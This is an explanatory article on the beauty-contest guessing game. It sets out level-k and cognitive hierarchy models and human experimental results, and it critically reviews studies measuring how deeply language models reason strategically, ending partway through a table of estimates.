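# Depth of strategic reasoning in language models in guessing games

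## The guessing game and how depth of reasoning is measured

In a guessing game, or beauty contest, each player secretly picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction p of the average wins a prize. The organizer announces p in advance, and most experiments set it at 2/3 or 1/2. A good guess depends on what the other players will guess, which depends in turn on what they expect of everyone else. Economists have used the game since the early 1990s to measure how many steps of this reasoning people carry out. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the game and compared their behavior with the results of the human experiments.

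The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average taste. To win, a reader has to ignore her own taste and predict what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes's contest corresponds to p = 1. Nagel (1995) pointed out in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* that an experimenter cannot tell steps of reasoning apart in that version, because a player who expects an average of 50 guesses 50 no matter how many steps of reasoning she takes. With p below 1, each further step produces a lower number.

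### Rules and equilibrium

Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, give an example with p = 3/4. Five players pick 5, 15, 20, 40 and 50. The average is 26, so the target is three quarters of that, 19.5, and the player who picked 20 wins. Players who tie split the prize, and the rest get nothing. The prize is the same whatever the winning number, so only closeness to the target matters.

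When p = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7, even if everyone picks 100. A guess above 66.7 can therefore never do better than 66.7 itself, so a rational player rules out all higher numbers. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects no guess above 66.7, which limits the target to 44.4, and she rules out everything above that. If she also believes that the others reason this way about one another, the upper limit falls to 29.6, then to 19.8, then to 13.2. After n rounds of elimination, the limit is 100·pⁿ. It falls below 1 in the twelfth round and keeps shrinking, so 0 is the only number that is never eliminated.

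Everyone choosing 0 is therefore the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Nagel also gives a short proof that it is the only one. Suppose that in some equilibrium the highest number anyone picks is k, and k is above 0. Then p times the average is below k, so whoever picked k would have a better chance of winning with a lower number, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The result holds only if p is below 1 and players may choose decimals. If players may pick only whole numbers and p is 2/3, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium.

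The arithmetic is easy, but each round of elimination requires a further assumption about the other players, first that they are rational, then that they believe the others are rational, and so on indefinitely. A player can follow the whole argument and still doubt that the other players have followed it.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Nagel's account of what people actually do starts from 50 instead of 100. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, or picks the midpoint because it catches the eye; either way the expected guess is 50. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, where a best reply is the choice that does best against what the others do or what one believes they will do. That is 50·p. A level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and in general

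guess at level k = 50·pᵏ.

A player who reasons k steps deep guesses 50 × p^k. Starting from k = 0, the guesses are 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9 for p = 2/3, and 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 for p = 1/2. Solving for k converts a guess into a depth, k = ln(guess/50) / ln(p). A guess of 10 is about four steps when p is 2/3 but only 2.3 steps when p is 1/2, so raw guesses from games with different multipliers are not comparable.

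Level-k players believe that everyone else reasons exactly one level below them. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) replaces this belief with a milder one. In its model, a step-k player believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, from 0 to k − 1, and gets their relative proportions right, but doesn't realize that some players think as many steps ahead as she does or more. The model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, in which a share f(k) = e^(−τ)·τᵏ/k! of the population takes k steps. Its one parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps.

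With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and the rest take more. A step-2 player sees only the first two groups, and 22 to 33 rescales to 40% and 60%. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 2/3 × 40 = 26.7. A level-2 player in the simpler model would have guessed 22.2. Carrying the same calculation further, for p = 2/3, gives this:

| Steps | Ceiling after elimination | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
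|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 22.3 |

The last column levels off because a player who thinks without limit eventually predicts correctly how this population plays. Its average guess is 33.5, so she settles on about 22.3. A guess of 22.3 counts as two steps in one model and as unlimited thinking in the other, so an estimate of depth means little unless the reader knows which model produced it.

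Across 24 beauty-contest data sets, Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61. They chose each τ to match the average guess in its data set, so τ largely restates that average, with lower guesses giving a higher τ. The fitted model also gets the spread of guesses roughly right (predicted and actual standard deviations correlate at 0.72), although they did not fit it to the spread.

### What people guess the first time

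Nagel's subjects were students who sat far apart in a classroom, in sessions of 15 to 18, and played for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. In the first round, the 67 students who played with p = 2/3 averaged 36.73, and the 48 who played with p = 1/2 averaged 27.05. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half of the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and few fell between the two. Between 6 and 10% were at level 3 or higher.

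These students had about five minutes and little money at stake. Three newspaper contests in 1997 gave readers a week or two to think and offered larger prizes, such as $800 in cash or a pair of transatlantic flights. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyzed nearly 8,000 entries. It appeared in a journal in 2002, and later work usually cites it as Bosch-Domènech et al. All three contests used p = 2/3. The average guess was 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, where 13 won; 25.47 in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, where 16.99 won; and 22.08 in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, where 14.7 won.

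The newspaper guesses peaked at 33, at 22 and at the equilibrium. There was no other notable peak between the second or third step and the equilibrium, and the researchers found nobody in the readers' comments who had stopped at four steps. People either stop early or reason all the way to the equilibrium. The share who reach it depends on who is playing: none of Nagel's German students, about 7% of Spanish undergraduates with a week to think, 13% of the newspaper readers, and 20 to 40% of game theorists.

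Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, also tested a sophisticated pool. In groups of 18, audiences at academic conferences on decision-making averaged 19 and students 29, according to the figures that Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, took from that work as a benchmark for language models. The data sets that Camerer and colleagues collected cover a wider range of people:

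| Players | Number | Mean first guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

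Several of these samples are tiny, and newspaper readers choose whether to enter. Still, the means range from 19 to 43, so anyone claiming that a language model guesses lower than people should specify which group.

### What changes over repeated rounds

All the figures so far come from one-shot play or from the first round of a longer game. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and after each one she wrote all the guesses, the mean and the target on the blackboard. In the four sessions with p = 2/3, the mean fell from between 32.9 and 39.7 in the first round to between 3.2 and 16.7 in the fourth. With p = 1/2, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1, though only three of the 48 students chose exactly 0. In two of the three p = 1/2 sessions, the mean rose in the last round, to 8.1 and 13.0, while the median kept falling, to 2 and 0.57. A few high guesses can raise the mean of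 a group of 16, which is a reason to look at medians.

Guesses fell over the rounds because players started reasoning from a lower number, with little change in how deeply they reasoned. Nagel found this by counting steps from the previous round's mean, instead of from 50, from the second round on. After a mean of 36, a two-step guess is 36 × 4/9 = 16, compared with 22.2 in the first round. Measured this way, two steps remained the most common choice in nearly every session and round.

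She proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't require players to reason about what others are thinking. After each round, players compare their guess, as a fraction of the previous round's mean, with the fraction that would have hit the target, and they shift toward that fraction in the next round. Among players who had just failed to win, 73% of the adjustments went in the direction this rule predicts.

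Ho, Camerer and Weigelt reported a larger set of repeated games in 1998, with several values of p, and guesses again fell over the rounds when p was below 1. The mean first guess was 38.9 for p = 0.7 and 49.4 for p = 0.9. In versions with p above 1, the equilibrium was 200, the top of the permitted range. Players first guessed around 150, but Camerer and colleagues note that they rapidly learned to play the equilibrium.

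### Why 0 usually loses, and what counts as overshoot

In the first round of Nagel's experiment with p = 2/3, the target was about 24.5. A player who guessed 0, the equilibrium, would have missed by 24.5, while one who guessed the group average of 36.7 would have missed by only 12.2. Even if half of the students had switched to 0, the target would still have been about 12. Guessing 0 is right when all players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, but the students did not fit that description.

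Deeper reasoning improves a guess only up to a point, which depends on what the opponents guess. In Nagel's sessions, that point was about two steps for both values of p. The best guess was roughly 25 when p was 2/3 and 13.5 when p was 1/2, and at least a quarter of the students guessed close to it.

Camerer and colleagues compared the economic value of the cognitive hierarchy and equilibrium forecasts in five sets of other games. For each forecast, they calculated what a player would have earned by best-replying to it and subtracted what the subjects actually earned. They compared this gain with the maximum gain, available to a player who knew the actual distribution of choices. Best-replying to the cognitive hierarchy forecast captured between 17 and 71% of the maximum gain. Best-replying to the equilibrium forecast captured between 3 and 39% in four of the sets, and earned less than the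 subjects did in the fifth.

Overshoot, then, means guessing closer to the equilibrium than the best reply to the actual opponents. In a large group the best reply is close to p times the average of the others' guesses. In a small group one's own guess pulls on the average too, and the number that hits the target exactly is p(M − 1)/(M − p) times the others' average, where M is the number of players. For 18 players and p = 2/3 the factor is 0.654 instead of 0.667, which is no great matter. (With a winner-take-all prize any number closer to the target than everyone else's does equally well, so the exact hit is a convenient reference point more than a unique optimum.)

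Overshoot should be measured from the best reply, not from the human average. If three players facing Nagel's students guessed 30, 20 and 5, all three would be below the students' average of 36.7 and would seem more sophisticated than people by that measure. Compared with the best reply of 24.5, however, 30 stops a little short, 20 goes slightly too far, and 5 overshoots by almost 20 points.

People also overestimate how far others will reason. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had correctly described the equilibrium. Of these readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 guessed higher, evidently because they doubted that everyone would reach the equilibrium, but 19 of them made too small an allowance for this and guessed below 10, when the winning number was 14.7.

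A different group of readers did much better by finding out how others would guess, which helped more here than further steps of reasoning. Twenty-one readers said they had first run a trial contest among friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with only 14% of all entries. One ran his trial online with 150 participants, and the winning number was 14.81. He then submitted 14.2 to the magazine and narrowly missed the prize.

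In self-play, every player is a copy of the same language model, so the best reply must be calculated from the model's own guesses. If all the copies choose 0, then 0 is the best reply and there is no overshoot, even if a human group would choose very different numbers.

### What a single guess leaves open

Any guess can be converted into a level, but different processes can produce the same guess. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) describe the main difficulty in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*. Someone who can think only three steps ahead makes the same guess as a fully rational player who expects the others to think two steps ahead. To separate the two in people, they used a two-player version of the game in which 0 can never lose. Only about 10% of students chose 0, so they concluded that most low-level guesses come from the guesser's own limits.

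The starting point of a player's reasoning is also uncertain. A guess of 22.2 is two steps down from 50, but it could also come from someone who expects naive players to guess around 33.3 and takes one step down from there. Hahn and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's guesses fit any form of step-by-step reasoning, whatever the starting belief and the mixture of opponents. Online workers played the game for six values of p between 0.3 and 1, without feedback. If a player reasons in steps, her guess must be 0 at p = 0 and rise with p along a curve that gets steeper. About 25% of players fitted that pattern. The level-k formula would have assigned a depth to every player from a single guess, including the roughly three quarters whose guesses across games did not fit any kind of step-by-step reasoning.

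A player can also reach the same number from memory. Lecturers often run the game in class, and a student who has seen it before can answer 0, or 22, without reasoning. For this reason, Grosskopf and Nagel admitted only first-year students with no previous exposure. The concern is greater for language models because their training text very likely includes the textbook solution and the published human results.

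### Three ways a language model might play

A model might guess too low, choosing 0 or a few points above it regardless of its opponents. That would be consistent with a model that has derived or memorized the equilibrium but gives too little weight to players who haven't.

The model might instead imitate people. Its guesses would then follow the human distribution, which averages in the twenties or thirties, clusters at 33 and 22, and includes some numbers that make little sense. Researchers who want artificial subjects for economic experiments would welcome this, but it is a mediocre way to play because the average human guess misses the target.

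Or the model might adjust its guess to its opponents. With p = 2/3, a model told that it faces students like those of Grosskopf and Nagel, whose guesses averaged 29, should guess about 19. Against the conference audiences, whose guesses averaged 19, it should guess about 13. To detect this adjustment, an experimenter has to change the opponents while keeping everything else the same. A model can also adjust in the right direction and still guess too low, as it would if it guessed 10 against the students and 5 against the conference audiences.

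## Sixteen human experiments replayed with five language models

Alekseenko and colleagues (*Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2025) made the closest comparison between language models and the older human experiments. They took 16 set-ups from five human studies and gave each one to five models: GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations old by the end of 2026.

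Each query stated the number of players, the multiplier p, the statistic that decides the winner (usually the average) and a short description of the opponents, such as "undergraduate students of various faculties". The model had to return a whole number and its reasoning. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times per model, each time in a fresh session without examples or feedback. All 4,000 answers were valid guesses.

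Each model played against opponents who were only described to it, and the researchers compared its mean guess with the mean of the people who had played the original game. The models' means were nearly always lower. When the described opponents were Nagel's students and p was 2/3, the model means ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, while the students had averaged 36.73. The researchers concluded that language models assume their competitors are more sophisticated than human players do.

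Two popular accounts of the study drew opposite conclusions. HSE University, where most of the team works, published a news item titled *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, which says the models play "too smart" and lose. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, wrote that the models often outperform humans. Comparing mean guesses can't settle which account is right, because the best guess is also below the human mean.

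### How far the guesses are from the target

The published means are enough to work out a better yardstick, although the paper does not do so. If a model joins 17 people whose guesses average m, the small-group formula from the previous section puts the guess that hits the target at

x = 17pm/(18 − p).

For Nagel's students with p = 2/3, m is 36.73 and x is 24.0. The table gives the same calculation for the four 18-player scenarios with a known human mean.

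| Opponents | p | People's mean | Guess that hits the target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, various faculties | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.0 | 16.22 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| Undergraduates, various faculties | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.1 | 12.72 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.2 | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
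| Conference audience | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.4 | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

Of the 20 model means, 18 are below the human mean, but only 11 are below the guess that hits the target, one of them by less than half a point. Llama guesses too low in every row and Gemini in three of the four. The two GPT models guess too low only in the first row, by about 2 points. Against the conference audience, they guess higher than the audience did, 8 or 9 points above the target. Claude comes closest to the target in three rows. So "overrates its opponents" is a fair description of Llama and mostly of Gemini, but a poor one of the other three models.

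The GPT models also hardly react to the multiplier p. When p drops from 2/3 to 1/2, the right guess against Nagel's students falls by 11 points, but GPT-4o's mean guess falls by 1.6.

The written explanations help to account for these differences. The researchers had GPT-4o sort all 4,000 of them by type of reasoning. About half of GPT-4o mini's explanations, and 42% of GPT-4o's own, stopped after one step. Claude went further but stopped at a finite number of steps in 86% of cases. Llama reasoned all the way to the equilibrium in 61%. Its low means therefore come largely from answers that go straight to 0, and a count of two or three extra steps would misdescribe them. (The sorting itself deserves some caution, since GPT-4o was one of the five players.)

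The result against experts is less firm than it looks in the table. The wording of the audience description may matter, because the paper refers to visitors to economics or psychology decision-making conferences in one place and to game theory conferences in another, and a model could reasonably expect lower numbers from game theorists. The framing of the game also matters. When the researchers recast it as a television challenge in which contestants put stones into a pot, GPT-4o's mean against the same audience fell to 7.64 and Claude's to 5.96. Four of the five models overshoot against experts under that framing, compared with two under the original.

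These results are mean answers, which are a rough guide to the chance of winning. A model that answered 0 half of the time and 48 the other half would average 24 but rarely win. The target also varies between groups of 17 people, and another player may guess closer to it.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 20 models won the 2/3 game against the recorded guesses of people on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. The models saw the averages of earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of their sessions, while GPT-5.4 won 8%. Whether the best models beat people depends on group size, since an equal share of the wins is 20% in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten.

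### How the guesses respond to the description of the opponents

Alekseenko and colleagues also made six comparisons to check whether each model's guesses moved in the expected direction when the scenario changed. A model should guess lower when p is 1/2 than when it is 2/3, lower against a conference audience than against students (in groups of two and of 18), lower against people with high scores on a reflection test than against low scorers (for both values of p), and lower against calm opponents than against angry ones. All five models' guesses moved in the expected direction in all six comparisons.

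The reflection test is a short quiz whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the human study behind these scenarios, by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2012), high scorers chose lower numbers. Castagnetti and colleagues (2023) found that anger made people play less well and sadness had no clear effect. The models gave these means:

| Opponents | Players | p | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
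|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reflection score | 24 | 1/2 | 5.36 | 9.40 | 16.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Low reflection score | 24 | 1/2 | 21.00 | 22.76 | 19.36 | 16.58 | 12.60 |
| High reflection score | 24 | 2/3 | 8.48 | 8.60 | 19.38 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Low reflection score | 24 | 2/3 | 27.88 | 30.44 | 23.86 | 24.92 | 23.10 |
| Angry | 3 | 0.7 | 25.38 | 31.92 | 35.64 | 5.28 | 10.06 |
| Sad | 3 | 0.7 | 15.28 | 30.32 | 22.52 | 13.74 | 2.40 |
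| Neither | 3 | 0.7 | 9.80 | 23.36 | 29.78 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The contrast between high and low scorers is large, more than 20 points for GPT-4o when p is 2/3, and probably too large. The paper gives only the direction of the human result, so the size of the contrast can't be compared directly. But GPT-4o's guess of 8.60 would hit the target only if the other 23 players averaged about 13, and Gemini's 0.38 only if they averaged less than 1. Game theorists average 19, and people who do well on a short quiz are unlikely to guess lower than that. Four of the five models, all but GPT-4o mini, therefore seem to exaggerate the contrast badly.

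Gemini and Llama also guessed 0 against people who were neither angry nor sad. Most people are in neither state most of the time, presumably including the undergraduates against whom Gemini averaged 14.86. The label "student" seems to have raised Gemini's guess, and without such a hint of inexperience it guessed the equilibrium of 0.

A comparison that the researchers left out of their six shows the limits of this kind of adjustment. All five models guessed higher against the first-year economics students than against Nagel's undergraduates, by between 1.5 points (GPT-4o mini) and 13 points (Llama). The real first-years guessed lower, averaging 29.31 compared with 36.73 for Nagel's undergraduates. The models probably guessed higher because the first-years were described more fully, with a mention, at least in the two-player version, that they had no formal training in game theory. Expecting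 higher guesses from such people is sensible, but it was wrong for these two groups, and a model cannot detect that error when its only information about its opponents is a label.

The models also adjusted their guesses when the rules changed. In three scenarios from a 1997 experiment by Duffy and Nagel, the target is half of the average, half of the median or half of the highest number. People guess much higher in the last version. Every model also guessed higher, though Claude went from 13.66 to 34.94 and Llama only from 2.76 to 6.52. People play the average and median versions alike, but GPT-4o went from 19.17 to 24.26 between the two.

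Larger models seem better able to adjust to their opponents. The researchers ran the same scenarios on five older Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The three smallest mostly guessed between 35 and 55 whoever their opponents were. With p = 1/2, the 8-billion version averaged 61.12 in one scenario, although the target could not exceed 50. The 70-billion version guessed 35.52 against first-years and 33.10 against the conference audience, while the 405-billion version guessed 29.36 and 11.59.

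Alekseenko and colleagues interpret the series as showing that larger models come closer to the equilibrium and are therefore "smarter". The change in responsiveness seems more interesting. Against the conference audience, the largest Llama guessed within a point of the target of 12.4. Against the first-years, it guessed 10 points too high, which almost exactly matched the students' own guesses.

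In a later experiment that varied only the opponents, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the 2/3 game against humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you", 50 times each. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. The median among those 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models.

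A guess of 20 is the best response to a large group that averages 30, which is near the middle of the range of averages for human groups. By that standard, these models, which include GPT-5 and o3, don't overestimate people in general.

Some of the remaining seven models failed to adjust their median guess to their opponents. Against all three kinds of opponent, the median was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. These are the guesses for zero steps, one step, two steps and the equilibrium, respectively. Judged by the 22 alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku would seem to think two steps about other players, but the identity of those players made no difference to its answer.

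Whether 0 is a good guess against other models depends on what they guess. Thirteen of the 21 models had a median guess of 0 against models like themselves, which is the best reply if the others also guess 0. GPT-4o averaged 11.62 in that condition. If every player guesses 11.62, the target is 7.7, so GPT-4o guessed too high against its own copies.

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, with the models ranking themselves above other AI and other AI above humans. Self-awareness isn't needed to explain the gap between humans and AI, since a model only has to expect computers to play closer to 0. The words "like you" lowered the models' median guesses by a further 1.15 points on average and did not change the median for more than half of the 21 models, though Kim points out that a model already at 0 cannot go lower.

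### The two-player game, where 0 cannot lose

With only two players and p below 1, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are a and b, with a below b, the target is p(a + b)/2, which is less than the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Any number below the midpoint is closer to a than to b, so a wins. For example, if the guesses are 0 and 30 and p is 2/3, the average is 15 and the target is 10. The player at 0 misses by 10 and the player at 30 by 20.

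A guess of 0 therefore beats every positive guess and ties with another 0. Any positive guess x also wins against an opponent who guesses higher than x, but it does worse than 0 against an opponent who guesses x or lower. This makes 0 weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any alternative and is strictly better than each alternative against some opponents. A player who sees this doesn't need to predict the other player's guess. The argument fails with three or more players. If the guesses are 0, 20 and 40, for example, the target is 13.3 and 20 wins.

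None of the five models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study averaged 0 in this game:

| Opponent | People's mean | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 35.57 | 21.70 | 25.96 | 23.60 | 22.58 | 18.66 |
| Member of a conference audience | 21.73 | 13.88 | 16.52 | 19.54 | 5.54 | 0.88 |

Llama came very close to always guessing 0 against the conference audience. Its mean and standard deviation are what 48 answers of 0 and two of 22 would produce. But it averaged 18.66 against a first-year student, where 0 wins just as surely. Its zeros probably reflect an expectation that experts will play the equilibrium, which happens to lead to the right move. In this game, any difference between guesses against the two opponents is a sign that a model has not worked out that 0 is the best guess against both, yet the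 researchers' checklist counts the lower guess against experts as a success.

The explanations support this reading. The researchers had GPT-4o check the 500 two-player answers for any that showed why 0 is at least as good as every other number, and it found none. In an answer that the paper reprints, GPT-4o mini assumes that naive opponents average around 50, takes two thirds of that, allows for some further thinking and chooses 22. This reasoning treats the game as if it had many players and leaves out the effect of the model's own number, which makes up half of the average.

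Like the models, about 90% of the students and 63% of the conference audience in Grosskopf and Nagel's original experiment failed to choose 0. These results don't support the claim in Dolan's article that missing this strategy is a fundamental difference between these models and human thinking. If anything, this is where the models most resemble people. The next section returns to the two-player game with reasoning models.

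### Playing a student or playing against one

The hardest problem in interpreting the 16 scenarios comes from one sentence in the prompt. After the opponents are described, the model is told "You are in the same group as the Opponents", with the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. The researchers wanted to put the model in the position of one of the original participants, such as a conference visitor, who knew without being told who they were and what sort of people they were among.

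But the sentence gives the model two tasks that call for different guesses. To imitate a typical student in Nagel's classroom, it should guess about 36.73, and to win against such students, it should guess about 24. GPT-4o's mean guess of 22.01 is far from the typical student's guess and close to the winning one, but the prompt doesn't determine which task it was attempting.

The scenarios with emotions and reflection scores have the same ambiguity. A model could guess higher in the angry condition because it is imitating an angry person or because it is predicting that angry people will guess high. The two popular accounts disagree about who had these traits, which HSE University attributes to the opponents and Dolan to the model.

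In a follow-up, the researchers added a sentence that explicitly gave the model the trait ("You are also experiencing anger"). Most means barely changed, although Llama's rose from 10.06 to 23.52. This suggests that the models had mostly adopted the role already, but the test can't separate role from strategy because the player and the opponents still share the trait. Separating them would require a calm player facing angry opponents, and the reverse.

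Kim's human condition avoids this problem because the prompt assigns the model no role, and it asks for a guess that will "maximize your chances of winning". Kim tested three of the same models against unspecified humans. GPT-4o averaged 20.66, Claude Sonnet 4 19.94 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.96. Gemini's mean was about 6 points higher than against Nagel's students and 21 points higher than against people in a neutral mood. The comparison is loose because Kim also gave Gemini and Claude the largest available reasoning budget.

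The original prompt includes the rule for deciding the winner but no prize and no instruction to try to win. The human participants played under various incentive schemes, and Alekseenko and colleagues list the lack of payoffs for the models as a limitation. The lack of a stated goal may matter more to a language model than the lack of money, because it leaves the model freer to answer as the character it has been given.

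Some models' answers changed a lot when all the scenarios were rerun with the prompt reworded using synonyms. Against Nagel's students with p = 2/3, Claude's mean hardly changed (16.22 to 16.96), but Gemini's fell from 14.86 to 7.46 and GPT-4o mini's rose from 22.24 to 33.52, from slightly below the target to far above it. The paraphrase may be partly responsible because it refers to the function's "value at p", while in the original the winner is closest to p of the average. The television version is clearer, but GPT-4o mini still averaged 28.98 in it. Llama answered 0 every time in ten of the 16 scenarios.

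The paper's significance tests don't capture this sensitivity to wording. They treat 50 answers to one prompt much like the guesses of 50 people, so they measure how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again. For GPT-4o mini, this gives an uncertainty of about half a point in the mean, but swapping in synonyms moved the mean by 11 points. In most cases, rewording the prompt didn't change the direction of the response to opponents, though it often changed the exact distance from the target.

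## Standard and reasoning models compared by estimated depth

A standard language model answers a question directly, while a reasoning model first works through a long chain of thought. The extra thinking should matter in a game where each further step of thought lowers the guess. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). They first released the study in 2024 and revised it in October 2025, but even its newest model, from May 2025, is now old.

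They concluded that reasoning models show more strategic depth than standard models and often match or exceed people. Their data support the comparison between models better than the comparison with people.

### Six versions of the game

In the baseline, 11 players guess with p = 2/3 and the average decides the winner. Each of the five other conditions changes one feature: p is 1/2, p is 4/3, there are only two players, the prompt omits the number of players, or the median replaces the average. Kader and Lee collected 100 independent answers from each model in each condition.

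The prompt told the model to "act as a human decision maker" and give the responses it liked most, and it described the opponents as human too. It included no prize and no instruction to try to win, so the task could reasonably be read as imitating a person. Alekseenko and colleagues' prompt has the same ambiguity.

Before the game, the researchers checked that the models understood it. One question listed ten opponents' guesses (0, 80, 43, 70, 21, 33, 37, 18, 50 and 50) and asked which number would win. With p = 2/3, any number from 22 to 31 wins. All six models answered the beauty contest questions correctly. They could therefore find a best reply when given the other players' numbers, so any difference in the game itself comes from what they did without those numbers.

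### From guesses to levels and τ

Kader and Lee estimated depth by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed guesses as probable as possible. They assumed six types of player: a level-0 type who picks any whole number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, levels 1 to 4, and an equilibrium type who picks 0. Every type except level 0 aims at its exact guess and misses by a random amount. The likelihood of the whole set of guesses is

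L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ fₖ · hₖ(yᵢ),

where fₖ is the share of type k and hₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that a player of that type makes guess yᵢ. A computer searches for the shares and the amount of noise that make L largest.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and all types are equally common. A guess of 23 is then about 19 times as likely to come from level 2, whose exact guess is 22.2, as from level 0, which guesses at random. A guess of 28 falls between the level 1 and level 2 guesses, so it most likely comes from level 0. Yet 28 is the right guess against a large group that averages 42. The method can therefore classify a player who forecasts the average well and multiplies it by 2/3 as level 0, because it assigns higher levels only to guesses near a few fixed numbers.

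The cognitive hierarchy estimate uses the same kind of likelihood, but the shares are no longer free. A Poisson distribution with mean τ sets all of them, and τ also determines what each type guesses:

sₖ = p · Σⱼ fₖ(j; τ) · sⱼ, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

Here fₖ(j; τ) is the share of step-j players among all players below step k. The beauty contest formula in Kader and Lee's paper leaves out the multiplier p. This must be a mistake, because without p every type would guess 50, and their worked example multiplies by p. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the same recursion with p included.

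Apart from the equilibrium, the types stop at step 4, so a τ above 4 is a sign that many answers were near the bottom of the scale. It isn't a count of the steps the model carried out.

### The estimates

The table gives τ for each condition, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Kader and Lee computed the intervals by repeatedly resampling the collected answers and re-estimating τ.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | o1-preview | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | People |
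|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | 2.87 (2.87–2.87) | 0.86 (0.79–0.91) | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 2.46 (2.39–2.72) | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) |
| p = 1/2 | 0.56 (0.56–0.79) | 1.50 (1.31–1.57) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 2.52 (2.52–2.99) | 2.83 (2.70–2.99) | 2.12 (1.99–2.12) | 1.08 (0.00–2.14) |
| p = 4/3 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.95 (0.74–0.96) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.36 (0.00–0.57) |
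| Two players | 0.87 (0.79–0.94) | 1.17 (1.12–1.24) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 7.09 (6.42–8.00) | 2.33 (2.24–2.42) | 1.86 (1.79–1.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Number unspecified | 0.83 (0.69–1.01) | 1.26 (1.18–1.34) | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 3.43 (3.11–3.76) | 2.15 (2.10–2.21) | 2.22 (2.01–2.41) | 3.01 (2.91–3.12) |
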